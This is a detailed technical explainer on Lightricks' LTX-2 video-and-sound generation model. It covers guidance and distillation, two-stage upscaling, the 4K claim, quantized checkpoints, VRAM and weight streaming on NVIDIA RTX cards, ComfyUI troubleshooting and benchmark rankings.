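Lightricks appears to count this way too. In *LTX-2 Pipelines*, the documentation for its generation software, a setting of 1.0 turns off both text and cross-modal guidance. Yet the example settings are the same as the paper's: 3 and 3 for video, and 7 and 3 for audio. HaCohen and colleagues may have copied them without converting them. In that case the real strengths in their formula were 2 and 2 for video and 6 and 2 for audio, and the example above would give 1.6 instead of 1.9. Anyone who writes their own version from the paper should first check which way its numbers are counted.

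The software also has a third kind of guidance that the paper's formula lacks, spatio-temporal guidance (STG). It runs the network again with self-attention disabled in one block, so that tokens there can't draw information from one another. This makes the prediction deliberately worse, and the software then moves the result away from it. According to LTX, this mainly helps to stop rigid objects from breaking up, so it might keep the frame of the bus shelter straight. The block is number 29, which is the thirtieth of 48 because the software counts from zero, although Lightricks' documentation describes it as the last.

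Strong guidance can also oversaturate the colours, because it makes the predictions too large. The software corrects for this by shrinking the guided prediction part of the way back to its original size. If guidance makes a prediction 1.9 times as large, the recommended setting of 0.7 reduces it to 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 1.9 = 1.27 times its original size.

### Eight steps instead of forty

Each kind of guidance adds one evaluation per step, so the total depends on which kinds the user turns on. When Lightricks released the weights, its software used only text guidance by default. The example in the 8 January edition of Lightricks' *LTX-2 Pipelines* (2026) has 40 steps and no cross-modal setting. LTX added controls for cross-modal guidance to its ComfyUI tools at the end of January. Some early clips from the downloaded model may therefore have been less well synchronised than those HaCohen and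 colleagues tested.

The distilled model takes eight steps and runs without guidance, so it needs only eight evaluations for a first version of the clip, far fewer than the full model. Engineers usually distil a diffusion model by training a copy to reach in a few steps what the original reaches in many, with the effect of guidance built in. The LTX-2 paper doesn't explain how Lightricks distilled this one.

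| Recipe | Steps | Evaluations per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, Lightricks' example at release | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Full model, Lightricks' later example | 40 | 4 | 160 |
| Full model, Hugging Face's defaults | 30 | 4 | 120 |
| Distilled model | 8 | 1 | 8 |

At three evaluations per step, as in the paper's formula, 40 steps would take 120 evaluations. The distilled model does a tenth of the work of the full model's original recipe and a twentieth of the later one. HaCohen and colleagues timed the model against Wan2.2 on a single step without guidance, so their comparison doesn't include this difference.

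The eight steps differ greatly in size. In a copy of Lightricks' settings uploaded by the Hugging Face user salmankhanpm, the noise level starts at 1.0, and each of the first four steps lowers it by 0.00625. The next three lower it to about 0.909, 0.725 and 0.422, and the last lowers it to zero. The model probably needs the small early steps because it settles the layout of the scene at high noise. Hugging Face warns users to supply these exact levels. If they request eight steps without them, the software spaces the levels differently and the quality drops without an error message.

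Distillation makes the model faster but not smaller. Good First Issue's *Align and expand official LTX-2 / LTX-2.3 pipeline support* (2026), a task list for software developers, notes that the number of parameters stays the same. The distilled model therefore takes up as much memory as the full one, unless the user stores its weights in fewer bits.

The distilled version also gives the user less control. Without guidance, negative prompts have no effect, and the user can't strengthen the link between picture and sound. Lightricks hasn't published a measured comparison of the two versions' quality. It describes the distilled LTX-2.5 as keeping "much more" of the full model's quality, prompt adherence and consistent motion, which implies that the earlier distilled versions lost a noticeable amount.

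People who want to keep guidance can save some time in other ways. Lightricks offers a method called gradient estimation, which it says maintains quality with 20 to 30 steps instead of 40. It also offers a second-order sampler, which accounts for how the direction changes within a step, so it can take larger steps.

### A small clip first, then a large one

Lightricks recommends generating in two stages. Suppose the user wants the street clip in full HD, 1920 by 1080 pixels. The model first generates it at about half a megapixel, for example 960 by 544. With 121 frames, that takes

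16 × 30 × 17 = 8,160 video tokens.

This base clip determines the composition, the movement and the match between picture and sound. At full size, the clip would have four times as many tokens, and self-attention would take 16 times as much computation in each of those 160 evaluations.

Next, a separate network called the spatial upscaler doubles the width and height of the video latent. It works on the latent directly, so the software doesn't have to decode the clip and encode it again. The street clip now has 32,640 tokens and measures 1920 by 1088 pixels, eight lines more than the user needs.

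The larger latent has room for finer detail, such as the weave of the coat. To generate it, the software mixes noise back in and denoises the clip a second time. The second pass starts at a noise level of 0.909375, so each number in the latent keeps only about 9% of its value. A number with a clean value of 2.0 and a noise value of −1.0 becomes

0.091 × 2.0 + 0.909 × (−1.0) = −0.73

The network can still recover the layout of the base clip, even though very little of the clip seems to be left, because a large picture has so many similar neighbouring tokens. But the second pass may well redraw small features, such as the woman's eyelashes or the lettering on the bus stop, so a good base clip doesn't guarantee a good final one.

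The second pass takes three steps, lowering the noise level from 0.909 to 0.725, then to 0.422, and finally to zero. Lightricks' documentation lists four steps, perhaps because someone counted the noise levels, including the final zero, instead of the steps.

For this pass, users of the full model can add a LoRA that makes it behave like the distilled model instead of loading the distilled model itself. Lightricks' examples apply the LoRA at a strength of 0.6 or 0.8 and Hugging Face's at 1.0, which is one more reason the same prompt can produce different clips in different software.

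The second pass also reduces the distilled model's overall advantage, because both versions need it. With four times as many tokens, each step takes between 4 and 16 times as long as a first-stage evaluation, depending on how much of the time goes on attention. Measured in first-stage evaluations, the full model with all its guidance takes between 172 and 208, and the distilled model between 20 and 56. The full model therefore does about four to nine times as much work overall, compared with 20 times as much in the first stage alone, excluding prompt encoding and clip decoding.

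### What happens to the sound and the frame rate

The spatial upscaler changes only the picture, and programs differ in how they handle the sound. According to the developers' task list, Lightricks' standard pipeline keeps the soundtrack from the first pass, while the fully distilled one returns the soundtrack from the second. Hugging Face's example adds noise to the audio as well as the picture and uses the second-pass soundtrack in both cases. Keeping the first soundtrack avoids new errors in the words, but the second pass redraws the lips, which must still match the sound.

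When the user supplies an audio recording, Lightricks' software holds the recording's latent fixed through both passes. It then puts the original recording into the finished file, so the audio VAE and vocoder can't degrade the sound.

Lightricks also published a temporal upscaler, which doubles the number of latent frames. It could turn a clip at 25 frames per second into one at about 50 without changing its duration. But Lightricks' documentation doesn't list it as a requirement for any pipeline, and the standard two-stage pipeline uses only the spatial upscaler. Users can instead request a higher frame rate from the start, because the model's position codes are in seconds. Doubling the frames this way roughly doubles the number of tokens from the first step on.

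In the two-stage process, the final clip's width and height must be multiples of 64, because the base clip is half that size and its dimensions must be multiples of 32. The requested size refers to the finished clip in Lightricks' two-stage software but to the base clip in Hugging Face's first example. A request for 768 by 512 pixels therefore produces a final clip of that size in Lightricks' software and one of 1536 by 1024 in Hugging Face's example.

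### Tiles, seams and drift

A full-HD latent may not fit in a graphics card's memory during the second pass, so HaCohen and colleagues divide it into overlapping tiles, each covering part of the frame and part of the clip. The network refines each tile separately, the software blends the overlaps, and the VAE decodes the result. Lightricks' documentation for the released two-stage pipeline describes the second pass without mentioning tiles, so people who download the model may not get tiling automatically.

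Tiling saves computation as well as memory. If the 32,640 tokens were split into four tiles of 8,160 with no overlap, self-attention would compare a quarter as many pairs of tokens. Overlaps reduce the saving a little.

The drawback is that tokens in one tile can't use information from tokens in another. Both tiles start from the same upscaled clip, so the woman's shoulder should be in the same place in each. The weave of her coat may differ, though, and blending the two versions could leave a soft or doubled strip where the tiles meet. Where one tile follows another in time, the weave could change partway through the clip. HaCohen and colleagues write that blending gives "seamless transitions" but publish no test of it. Brickwork or small lettering across a boundary would be a better test than a plain surface such as the sky, which should cause little trouble.

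Hugging Face recommends decoding large clips in tiles too, because memory can still run out at that stage.

One user, bgyngell, reported another failure of the second pass in *A2Vid two-stage (LTX-2.5)*, on the Hugging Face page for LTX-2.5. In a clip generated from recorded speech and a still picture of the speaker, the pass corrupted the latents that the picture didn't hold fixed. Comparing the decoded base clip with the final one is a quick way to check for the same fault.

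Drift is a separate problem, caused by a clip's length rather than its resolution. HaCohen and colleagues found that in clips longer than about 20 seconds, the scene could gradually change, the sound could fall out of sync with the picture, and scenes could become less varied. A second pass is unlikely to fix this because it takes its layout and movement from the base clip.

### Is it really native 4K at 50 frames per second?

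In the January announcement, Johnson wrote that LTX-2 makes up to 20 seconds of video with sound "rendered at native 4K resolution and up to 50 fps". "Native" normally means that a model generates a picture at its final size. HaCohen and colleagues instead describe a base clip with half a megapixel per frame, which later stages enlarge to 1080p. A 4K frame has 3840 by 2160 pixels, or 8.3 megapixels, about 16 times as many as a frame of the base clip.

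The hosted service did offer 4K. LTX's *Supported Models* lists the sizes and durations customers could order while LTX-2 was still available on the service. The next table compares them with the other descriptions.

| Description | Resolution | Frames per second | Longest clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson's announcement | "native 4K" | up to 50 | 20 seconds |
| LTX-2 paper | 1080p | not stated | 20 seconds |
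| Hosted LTX-2, fast version | 1080p | 25 | 20 seconds |
| Hosted LTX-2, fast version | 1080p | 50 | 10 seconds |
| Hosted LTX-2, fast and pro versions | 4K | 25 or 50 | 10 seconds |

Customers could therefore get 4K at 50 frames per second, but only for 10 seconds. For 20-second clips, they had to use the fast version at 1080p and 25 frames per second. Johnson's sentence is accurate only as a list of separate maximums, and even then "native" doesn't describe the method in the paper. LTX doesn't explain how the service reached 4K. It may have enlarged the clip again or started from a larger base clip.

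Lightricks' documented two-stage pipeline for the downloaded weights produces video well below 4K. It doubles the width and height once, and the example in the model card for LTX-2.5 goes from 960 by 544 to 1920 by 1088 pixels. To reach 4K with one doubling, the base clip would have to be 1920 by 1088, which is four times as many pixels as in the paper. The rules about multiples of 64 allow this, so a user with enough memory could try it, but Lightricks doesn't document the resulting quality.

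Generating 20 seconds at full 4K and 50 frames per second without any enlargement would be much harder. The clip would have 1,001 frames, and after padding the height to 2176 pixels it would need

126 × 120 × 68 = 1,028,160 video tokens.

That is 16 times as many tokens as at the base size, so self-attention would take 256 times as much computation at every step. This is a good reason to enlarge clips instead, as Lightricks does.

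The claim about 50 frames per second is better supported, since both the model and the hosted service accept that rate. The practical way to get 4K at home is to finish the clip at 1080p and enlarge it afterwards. NVIDIA supplies a separate upscaler for this on its RTX cards.

LTX kept the 10-second limit on 4K for LTX-2.3 and LTX-2.5. The pro version of LTX-2.5, which costs more and aims for higher fidelity, couldn't generate 4K until 2 September 2026, according to LTX's changelog. In November the company added a separate service that enlarges any finished video to as much as 8K.

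### Several shots in one clip

With LTX-2 and LTX-2.3, a user who wanted to show the woman first from across the street and then in close-up had to make two clips and edit them together. The second clip started from new noise, so her face, coat and accent could change unless the user supplied a picture, a recording or a LoRA to keep them the same.

LTX-2.5 can generate both shots in a single clip, which LTX calls native multi-shot generation. The company hasn't explained how it trained the model to keep faces and voices the same across a cut, but the existing design helps. Both shots are part of the same latent, so through self-attention the close-up's tokens can draw on the woman's face and coat in the wide shot. The audio tokens can draw on one another in the same way, which should help keep her accent the same after the cut.

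However, a cut is difficult for the VAE because it can fall in the middle of the eight frames that one latent frame covers. The same tokens then have to represent both the street before the cut and the woman's face after it. Any resulting error would probably appear as a smeared or mixed frame, so the cut is a good place to check in the finished clip.

All the shots have to fit within the time limit for one clip. On the hosted service, the limit is 20 seconds for the fast version at up to 1080p and 24 or 25 frames per second, and 10 seconds for the pro version. Three or four shots in 10 seconds leave little time for dialogue. If users let the model set the length, LTX says a sequence of several shots will run longer than a single action. Users who supply a picture for the last frame can't use this option, because the software needs the clip's end time in advance.

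People moving from LTX-2 may also want to check their old negative prompts. The one in Hugging Face's LTX-2 examples includes the word "transition", which could discourage the full version of LTX-2.5 from making cuts. The distilled version ignores the negative prompt.

LTX has published no figures on how often a face or voice stays the same across a cut. A prompt in which two similar-looking people both speak before and after a cut would be a hard test, since LTX-2 sometimes gave lines to the wrong speaker even within one shot.

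## Running LTX-2 on a PC with an NVIDIA RTX card

At full precision, LTX-2 is too large to fit in the graphics memory (VRAM) of any GeForce RTX card, NVIDIA's line for home computers. It still runs on many of them because software can store each weight in fewer bits and keep part of the model in the computer's ordinary memory until it is needed.

### The released files and their size

Lightricks lists seven checkpoints, or files of trained weights, on the LTX-2 model card.

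| Checkpoint | What it is | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, bf16 | The original weights, at 16 bits each | about 40 GB |
| Full model, FP8 | Many of the weights cut to 8 bits | 27 GB |
| Full model, NVFP4 | Many of the weights cut to 4 bits | 14.5 GB for the diffusion transformer alone |
| Distilled model, bf16 | The eight-step version | 40 GB |
| Distilled LoRA | Makes the full model behave like the distilled one | 7.7 GB |
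| Spatial upscaler | Doubles the width and height of a latent | about 1 GB |
| Temporal upscaler | Doubles the number of latent frames | not listed |

There is also an FP8 version of the distilled model, which codeshrew (2026), a blogger with an RTX 3090, tested against the 16-bit one.

The distilled LoRA file on Lightricks' Hugging Face page is 7.67 GB. nathanshipley's *LTX Video 2* (2026), a collection of advice from about 44,500 Discord messages, lists it as 384 MB, but the 384 in the file's name is almost certainly the LoRA's rank.

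On 13 January, Jukka Seppänen (2026) wrote in *LTXV2 comfy* that early copies of the distilled model contained the wrong video VAE, and that the correct one should give much more detail. Clips from the first week may therefore make the distilled model look worse than it is.

### Will it fit on the card?

The diffusion transformer has about 18.9 billion weights. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, they take 37.8 GB. They would take 18.9 GB at 8 bits and 9.5 GB at 4 bits.

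The real files are larger because some layers stay at 16 bits. The FP8 checkpoint is 13.2 GB smaller than the 16-bit one. Converting a weight from 16 bits to 8 saves one byte, so Lightricks must have converted about 13.2 billion of the roughly 20 billion weights in the file, which also contains the VAEs and text connectors. If all of the converted weights are in the transformer, the FP8 transformer takes 24.6 GB. Seppänen, who publishes as Kijai, offers a version with nearly everything at 8 bits, which takes 20.4 GB. The Hugging Face user DeepBeepMeep extracted the transformer from the NVFP4 checkpoint, and it takes 14.5 GB rather than 9.5 GB.

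Makers of graphics cards measure memory in binary gigabytes, which are about 7% larger than the decimal gigabytes used for file sizes, so a 24 GB card holds 25.8 GB of files. The table shows how much memory is left on each size of card after loading only the transformer.

| Version of the transformer | Size | 12 GB card | 16 GB card | 24 GB card | 32 GB card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 37.8 GB | too big | too big | too big | too big |
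| Lightricks' FP8 | 24.6 GB | too big | too big | 1.2 GB | 9.8 GB |
| Kijai's 8-bit | 20.4 GB | too big | too big | 5.4 GB | 14.0 GB |
| NVFP4 | 14.5 GB | too big | 2.7 GB | 11.3 GB | 19.9 GB |

The remaining VRAM has to hold the clip while the network processes it. In the 1080p version of the street clip, the feed-forward layer expands each of 32,640 tokens to 16,384 numbers, which take up about 1.1 GB at two bytes each. Other data has to be in VRAM at the same time, so the FP8 checkpoint is a very tight fit on a 24 GB card, even though the transformer alone is just small enough.

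Gemma 3, the language model that encodes the prompt, adds 12 billion weights, or about 24 GB at 16 bits. codeshrew used a compressed copy that took 8.8 GB. Even a 32 GB card has little memory left after loading that copy and the FP8 transformer.

LTX warns that going from 720p to 1080p multiplies memory use by about 2.25, and that doubling the number of frames doubles it. Those ratios make sense for the clip's data, but the model's weights take the same space whatever the clip's resolution or length.

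### Quantization and what it costs in quality

Quantization means storing weights in fewer bits. *LTX-2.5 FP8 + NVFP4 Quantized Weights*, a set of files that a user made from the newest model, uses a common method for FP8. The method scales each weight matrix so that its largest weight becomes 448, the largest number FP8 can represent.

Suppose the largest weight is 0.896. The scale factor is then 0.896 / 448 = 0.002. A weight of 0.037 becomes 0.037 / 0.002 = 18.5, but the nearest values FP8 can represent are 18 and 20. The software stores 18, which converts back to 0.036. The error is about 3%, but its effect is reduced because each output of a layer combines thousands of weights, and their errors partly cancel.

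NVFP4 is much coarser, with only 15 different values. It compensates with a separate scale factor for every 16 weights, so one unusually large weight affects only the others in its group. Including the scale factors, each weight takes up about 4.5 bits.

NVIDIA's Blackwell cards, which include the RTX 50 series and professional models, have hardware that calculates directly in NVFP4. RTX 40 cards have it for FP8 but not for NVFP4. RTX 30 cards have neither, but they can store the weights in FP8 and convert them back to 16 bits for each calculation. This saves as much memory as calculating in FP8, but much less time. NVIDIA's *Quick Start Guide For LTX-2 In ComfyUI* (2026) recommends the 8-bit version of the full model for RTX 40 cards and newer.

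Even on a card that supports NVFP4, ComfyUI can use the format's fast calculations only with a version of PyTorch built for version 13.0 of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform. With a PyTorch build for an older CUDA version, the model still works, but it can take up to twice as long as with FP8.

codeshrew compared 16-bit and FP8 clips side by side at 1080p and couldn't reliably tell them apart. This is weak evidence, since one person was judging their own clips, but a large loss in quality would have been hard to miss. LTX also describes the quality loss from FP8 as minimal. The Discord users in nathanshipley's guide preferred FP8 to GGUF, another format for compressed weights, when they had enough VRAM.

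The quality loss from NVFP4 is less clear, as NVIDIA and Lightricks give no measurements of it for LTX-2. DDB, who made NVFP4 files for LTX-2.5, checked that they loaded on an RTX 4090 but listed a comparison of finished clips from the same seed as pending. NVFP4 can represent few distinct values, so small lettering and fast hand movements would be sensible things to check.

### Making room with weight streaming

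When the model doesn't fit in the card's memory, ComfyUI can keep some layers in the computer's main memory and copy each one to the card when the network needs it. NVIDIA calls this weight streaming. It works because LTX-2's transformer uses its 48 blocks one after another, so most of the weights are idle at any moment.

A full-speed PCIe 4.0 slot, which connects the card to the rest of the computer, can carry about 32 GB per second, so copying the whole FP8 transformer to the card would in theory take 0.8 seconds. The distilled model needs eight evaluations for the base clip and three more for the larger one, so copying the transformer for every evaluation would add only about nine seconds. The full model with all its guidance needs 160 evaluations for the base clip alone, which would add more than two minutes.

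ComfyUI reduces the delay by copying the weights for later layers while the card is still calculating with earlier ones. It also reserves a fixed area of system memory that the card can copy from directly. In ComfyUI's tests, these changes increased speed by 10% to 50%, but only for models that don't fit in VRAM. The gains were smaller when the card was in a slot with half as many data lanes.

According to NVIDIA, an RTX 5090, which has 32 GB of VRAM, generates a four-second clip at 720p and 24 frames per second in about 25 seconds. An eight-second clip takes three minutes because the card runs out of VRAM and weight streaming starts. Twice as many tokens should take two to four times as long to compute, or 50 to 100 seconds, so streaming and other overheads account for at least 80 seconds of the three minutes. NVIDIA doesn't name the checkpoint, but it must have been quantized, since the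 16-bit transformer is too big for the card.

Streaming shifts much of the memory demand from the graphics card to system memory. On codeshrew's computer, which had 64 GB, the FP8 model used about 45 GB of it at its peak and another 10 GB of swap, which is disk space used as overflow memory. The 16-bit model used 33 GB of swap and took about 13 minutes to load and produce a first clip, compared with three and a half minutes for FP8.

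Lightricks' own software has similar settings. According to LTX's *PyTorch API*, one option streams each layer from system memory, and another reads the weights from disk when needed, which uses the least memory but is slower.

### The prompt encoder and the decoder

The text encoder, Gemma, runs once before denoising starts, and the video decoder runs after denoising ends. The software can therefore load Gemma, encode the prompt and remove Gemma from the card before loading the transformer. This adds some loading time, but Gemma and the transformer never have to fit in the card's memory together.

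People with very little VRAM can use a free ComfyUI node that sends the prompt to LTX's servers for encoding, though this defeats part of the purpose of running the model at home.

Decoding is a common point of failure because expanding the latent into video takes so much memory. The finished 1080p street clip has about 758 million colour values, which take 1.5 GB at 16 bits, and the decoder's inner layers need several times that. Tiled decoding avoids this peak in memory use by decoding overlapping pieces of the frame one at a time.

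In the Hugging Face discussion *LTX 2.5 I2V basic workflow on ComfyUI is stuck forever*, the owner of an RTX 3090 could generate five seconds of video but not ten. The program stopped at the decoder without an error message. Another user suggested reducing the tile size from 768 to 512, which cuts each tile's area by 56%, and this solved the problem. A third participant had the same trouble with an RTX 5090 and 192 GB of system memory, so the tile size in the standard workflow was too large for long clips.

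### NVIDIA's speed and memory figures

At CES in January, NVIDIA (2026) announced that ComfyUI ran three times as fast with NVFP4 on RTX 50 cards and used 60% less VRAM. With FP8, it ran twice as fast and used 40% less VRAM. In March, NVIDIA repeated the memory figures but lowered the speedup figures to 2.5 times for NVFP4 and 1.7 times for FP8.

| NVIDIA's figures | January speed | March speed | VRAM saved |
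|---|---|---|---|
| NVFP4 | 3× | 2.5× | 60% |
| FP8 | 2× | 1.7× | 40% |

NVIDIA doesn't explain the change. It also reports January's figure inconsistently, as "up to" three times in the main announcement but as an average of three times in *Open Source AI Tool Upgrades Speed Up LLM and Diffusion Models* (2026), a post for developers.

All of these speeds include a 40% gain from other improvements to ComfyUI since September 2025, which people get with any format. Dividing by 1.4 gives the speedup from the format itself. For NVFP4, that is about 2.1 times by the January figure and 1.8 times by the March one, close to the doubling that ComfyUI reports. For FP8, it is only 1.4 or 1.2 times, so the main reason to use FP8 is to save memory.

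NVIDIA's March test used an RTX 5090 to generate clips of 512 by 768 pixels and 100 frames in 20 steps. Such a clip has about 5,000 video tokens, roughly a third as many as the street clip at 720p. According to NVIDIA, the NVFP4 gain comes from the linear layers, which multiply tokens by the stored weights. Comparing tokens with each other is a separate calculation that takes up a larger share of the computation as clips get larger, so the gain is likely to be smaller at 1080p than in the March test.

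NVIDIA says NVFP4 cuts memory use by 60%, and LTX-2's NVFP4 transformer is 62% smaller than the 16-bit one. For FP8, NVIDIA gives a general figure of 40% and a figure of 30% for LTX-2. The whole FP8 checkpoint is 33% smaller than the 16-bit one.

### Upscaling to 4K with RTX Video

RTX Video Super Resolution, which NVIDIA originally developed for video streamed in a browser, enlarges finished video on an RTX card. It uses a small neural network to sharpen edges and remove compression artefacts. Unlike LTX-2's second pass, it doesn't use the prompt or generate the scene again, so it is unlikely to change the woman's face or lip movements, but it also can't do much to fix a badly formed hand.

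At CES, NVIDIA said the ComfyUI version would arrive in February, and it was available by March. NVIDIA recommends enlarging 720p clips by a factor of three and 1080p clips by a factor of two. LTX-2 limits which picture sizes can be used, so neither gives exactly the 3840 by 2160 pixels of 4K. A 1280 by 704 clip becomes 3840 by 2112, and a 1920 by 1088 clip becomes 3840 by 2176, which needs cropping.

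TweakTown's *Upscale AI-generated videos to 4K from 720p with NVIDIA's RTX Video* (2026) reported that the total time for a 10-second 4K clip from a model like LTX-2 falls from 10 minutes to three. The article doesn't give the card, the checkpoint or the number of steps. The saving is believable if a slow upscaler took up most of the 10 minutes. NVIDIA says other popular upscalers take minutes for a clip of this length and that its own is 30 times faster, which would cut a seven-minute upscaling job to 14 seconds.

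Generating the smaller clip with LTX-2 therefore takes most of the three minutes. RTX Video doesn't speed up that step, so someone who only wants 720p or 1080p saves no time.

### Official requirements and users' timings

In its documentation, Lightricks asks for a card with at least 32 GB of VRAM, and the RTX 5090 is the only GeForce card with that much. NVIDIA's guide also has settings for cards with much less memory. It recommends four-second clips with 20 steps, at 720p on cards with 24 GB or more and at 540p on cards with 8 to 16 GB.

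The two companies seem to mean different things when they say how much memory a card needs. An 8 GB card can run the model only by streaming most of it, and Lightricks doesn't promise that this will work. LTX's earlier guide to local generation says the 32 GB minimum assumes the distilled model in FP8, and that the full two-stage process is meant for 80 GB or more. LTX's guide to consumer cards says 32 GB is enough for the full 16-bit model, but this is possible only with streaming because the weights alone are bigger than that.

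The next table shows timings that people have published, with LTX-2.5 included for comparison.

| Model and checkpoint | Card | Clip | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTX-2, distilled FP8 | RTX 3090, 24 GB | 720p, 121 frames | 96 seconds | codeshrew |
| LTX-2, distilled FP8 | RTX 3090, 24 GB | 1920 × 1088, 121 frames | 198 seconds | codeshrew |
| LTX-2, distilled, precision not stated | RTX 4090, 24 GB | 720p, 121 frames | about 6 seconds | nathanshipley |
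| LTX-2, checkpoint not stated | RTX 5090, 32 GB | 720p, 4 seconds at 24 fps | about 25 seconds | NVIDIA |
| LTX-2.5, checkpoint not stated | RTX 3090, 24 GB | 5 seconds, size not stated | about 150 seconds | Hugging Face discussion |
| LTX-2.5, checkpoint not stated | RTX 5090, 32 GB | 720 × 1280, 15 seconds | about 3 minutes | Hugging Face discussion |

codeshrew's results from February are the most useful because they give all the settings. Both times are for a computer that already had the model in memory, and the first 720p clip after starting took about three and a half minutes. The 1080p clip has 2.3 times as many pixels but took only about twice as long, probably because some of the work doesn't depend on the size of the picture.

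The six-second figure for an RTX 4090 can't be for the same job as the 3090's time, because the 4090 is nowhere near 16 times faster. The figure, which nathanshipley credits to Kijai, may cover only the denoising steps or only the half-size first pass. It isn't a reliable guide for anyone planning to buy a card.

Less information is available for cards with less memory. nathanshipley's guide mentions an RTX 4070 Ti Super with 16 GB running a compressed version and says that 8 GB cards can work with at least 64 GB of system memory, but it gives no timings for either. The developer maybleMyers published settings for a 609-frame clip on a 24 GB card, but not the clip's resolution or how long it took to generate. At 25 frames per second, the clip would be longer than the official limit of 20 seconds.

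For LTX-2, a 24 GB card with 64 GB of system memory is a reasonable setup for five-second clips. A 16 GB card from the RTX 50 series can hold the NVFP4 transformer with 2.7 GB to spare, though larger clips may still need weight streaming. A 12 GB card has to stream part of every version in the table of sizes. The official minimums of 32 GB of system memory look too low, since codeshrew's computer used 45 GB even with FP8.

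### ComfyUI and its typical failures

ComfyUI shows the process as a diagram of connected boxes, called nodes, each of which performs one step, such as loading the encoder or decoding the video. A user installs the program, opens the template browser, picks an LTX template, lets ComfyUI download the files, writes a prompt and starts the job. Since March, ComfyUI has also offered a simpler view that shows only the prompt and main settings.

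codeshrew tried several settings that online guides recommend and found that they ruined clips from the distilled model. These guides were written for the full model. Guidance at a strength of 4 badly distorted the colours, because distillation had already built guidance into the weights. Raising the second pass from three steps to five produced people with their heads on backwards.

The next table adds failures that LTX, NVIDIA, ComfyUI and the Discord users describe.

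| What happens | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The program runs out of memory, or the whole computer freezes | VRAM is full | Fewer frames or a lower resolution, and only one in-context LoRA at a time |
| Generation stops at the very end | The decoder's tiles are too large | A tile size of 512 |
| The video is completely black | The frame count isn't one more than a multiple of 8, or the text encoder is missing | 121 frames, then check that the encoder loaded |
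| NVFP4 is slower than FP8 | The wrong version of PyTorch | A version built for CUDA 13.0 |
| The colours are badly distorted | Guidance is on with the distilled model | A guidance setting of 1.0 |
| Almost nothing moves | The resolution is too low, or the prompt describes a photograph | 720p or more, and a prompt about events |
| The clip ignores the picture supplied for its last frame | The picture's influence is too weak | A strength of 1.0 and a clip of about five seconds |

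In workflows that start and end with a user's pictures, the software adds extra latent frames for those pictures. The video can also come out black if a node called LTXVCropGuides doesn't remove these frames before decoding.

For some users, the full model crashes on a card that runs the distilled one, which LTX's guide calls normal. Two causes seem likely. Guidance can double the working memory or more if the software makes several predictions at once, and the full model's second pass usually loads the 7.7 GB distilled LoRA as well. The guide lists the larger number of steps among the reasons, but that seems less likely because the steps run one after another and should take more time rather than more memory.

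### LTX Desktop

LTX Desktop is a free video editor with the model built in. It puts generated clips straight onto a timeline and doesn't use the diagram of nodes. On Windows, the user runs an installer, and the program downloads the models the first time it starts. If Windows warns that it doesn't recognise the program, LTX tells users to choose "More info" and then "Run anyway".

The installation can fail during the download. LTX-2 needs at least 100 GB of free disk space, or 160 GB with extra LoRAs, and users may have to sign in to Hugging Face and accept the licence before downloading the model.

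The other common disappointment is that local generation isn't available. Version 1.3.0 requires an NVIDIA card with 24 GB of VRAM (32 GB is recommended) and 32 GB of system memory. On a weaker computer, the editor still opens but shows the notice "Coming soon to your device" in place of the local generator. An earlier help page from LTX said that local generation might work with 16 GB, so some people may lose a feature they were using when they update.

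No data has to leave the computer if the user chooses the local text encoder. LTX Desktop collects basic usage statistics, but users can turn this off during setup.

### What LTX-2.5 needs

LTX-2.5 has 22 billion parameters, so its weights take about 44 GB at 16-bit precision, 22 GB at 8-bit and 11 GB at 4-bit. Lightricks now publishes the transformer, text encoder and decoders as separate files, so people can mix precisions more easily. Runpod, which rents out graphics cards, puts the 16-bit files for the distilled model at about 66 GiB, or 71 GB. *LTX-2.5 render subset*, a collection of the 8-bit files that ComfyUI loads for one clip, totals 39.7 GB. The transformer takes 21.5 GB of that and the new Gemma 4 encoder takes 15.4 GB.

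LTX's *System Requirements* set a minimum of 32 GB of VRAM and 32 GB of system memory. LTX's *How to Run a Video Generation Model Locally* recommends the distilled model in FP8 for a 32 GB card and describes smaller cards as unsupported. But LTX Desktop runs the same model on 24 GB, and the owner of the RTX 3090 in the Hugging Face discussion also got LTX-2.5 working on 24 GB.

The two pages also list different CUDA requirements, one 12.7 or newer and the other 13.2. ComfyUI users with an RTX 50 card will want at least 13.0 anyway for NVFP4. According to Lightricks' model card, only the distilled LTX-2.5 comes in that format.

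The text encoder is now also a problem on a 12 GB card. DDB's 4-bit copy of Gemma 4 peaked at 12.8 GB while encoding a short prompt, which would fill the card. Encoding prompts on LTX's servers or offloading part of the encoder to system memory avoids this.

Decoding can take up much of the time with LTX-2.5. It took a minute and a half for the 15-second clip on the RTX 5090, as long as all the earlier steps combined. People who are short of memory or time can use the convolutional decoder for drafts and the diffusion decoder for the final version. To test a card's limits, LTX suggests starting with 49 frames at 512 pixels and raising the resolution first, then the length.

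## How good the output is

LTX-2 was probably the best open-weight model for video with sound when Lightricks released it. In independent tests, it ranks ahead of Ovi but behind Veo 3.1 and Sora 2. Lightricks, however, claimed that people rate LTX-2's clips about as highly as those from Google and OpenAI.

### Lightricks' preference study

In the LTX-2 paper, HaCohen and colleagues had people judge clips from LTX-2 and other models on how real the picture looked, how good the sound was and how well the two matched in time. LTX-2 scored well above Ovi, and the researchers called its scores "comparable" to those of Veo 3 and Sora 2.

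The paper doesn't include the scores, the number of participants or the prompts, so it's hard to know what "comparable" means. If LTX-2 had won 20 of 50 comparisons with Veo 3, for example, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way, and a real preference for Veo 3 could be mistaken for a tie. The result against Ovi is easier to believe, because later tests by other people agree with it.

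### The Artificial Analysis ranking

HaCohen and colleagues also cite a public ranking by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. On 6 November 2025, LTX-2 ranked third among models that animate a supplied picture and fourth among those that work from text alone. It was above Sora 2 Pro and Wan2.2, Alibaba's open-weight model for silent video.

Such rankings come from blind votes. A voter watches two clips that different models made from the same prompt, without knowing which model made which, and picks one. According to Artificial Analysis' *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology*, the company then fits a statistical model to all the votes at once and gives each video model an Elo rating, like those of chess players. On the usual Elo scale, the chance that a voter prefers model A to model B is

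P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. Equal ratings give 50%, a lead of 100 points gives 64% and a lead of 200 gives 76%. Only the gap between two models on the same board has a meaning. A rating of 1,000 on one board may be better or worse than 1,000 on another.

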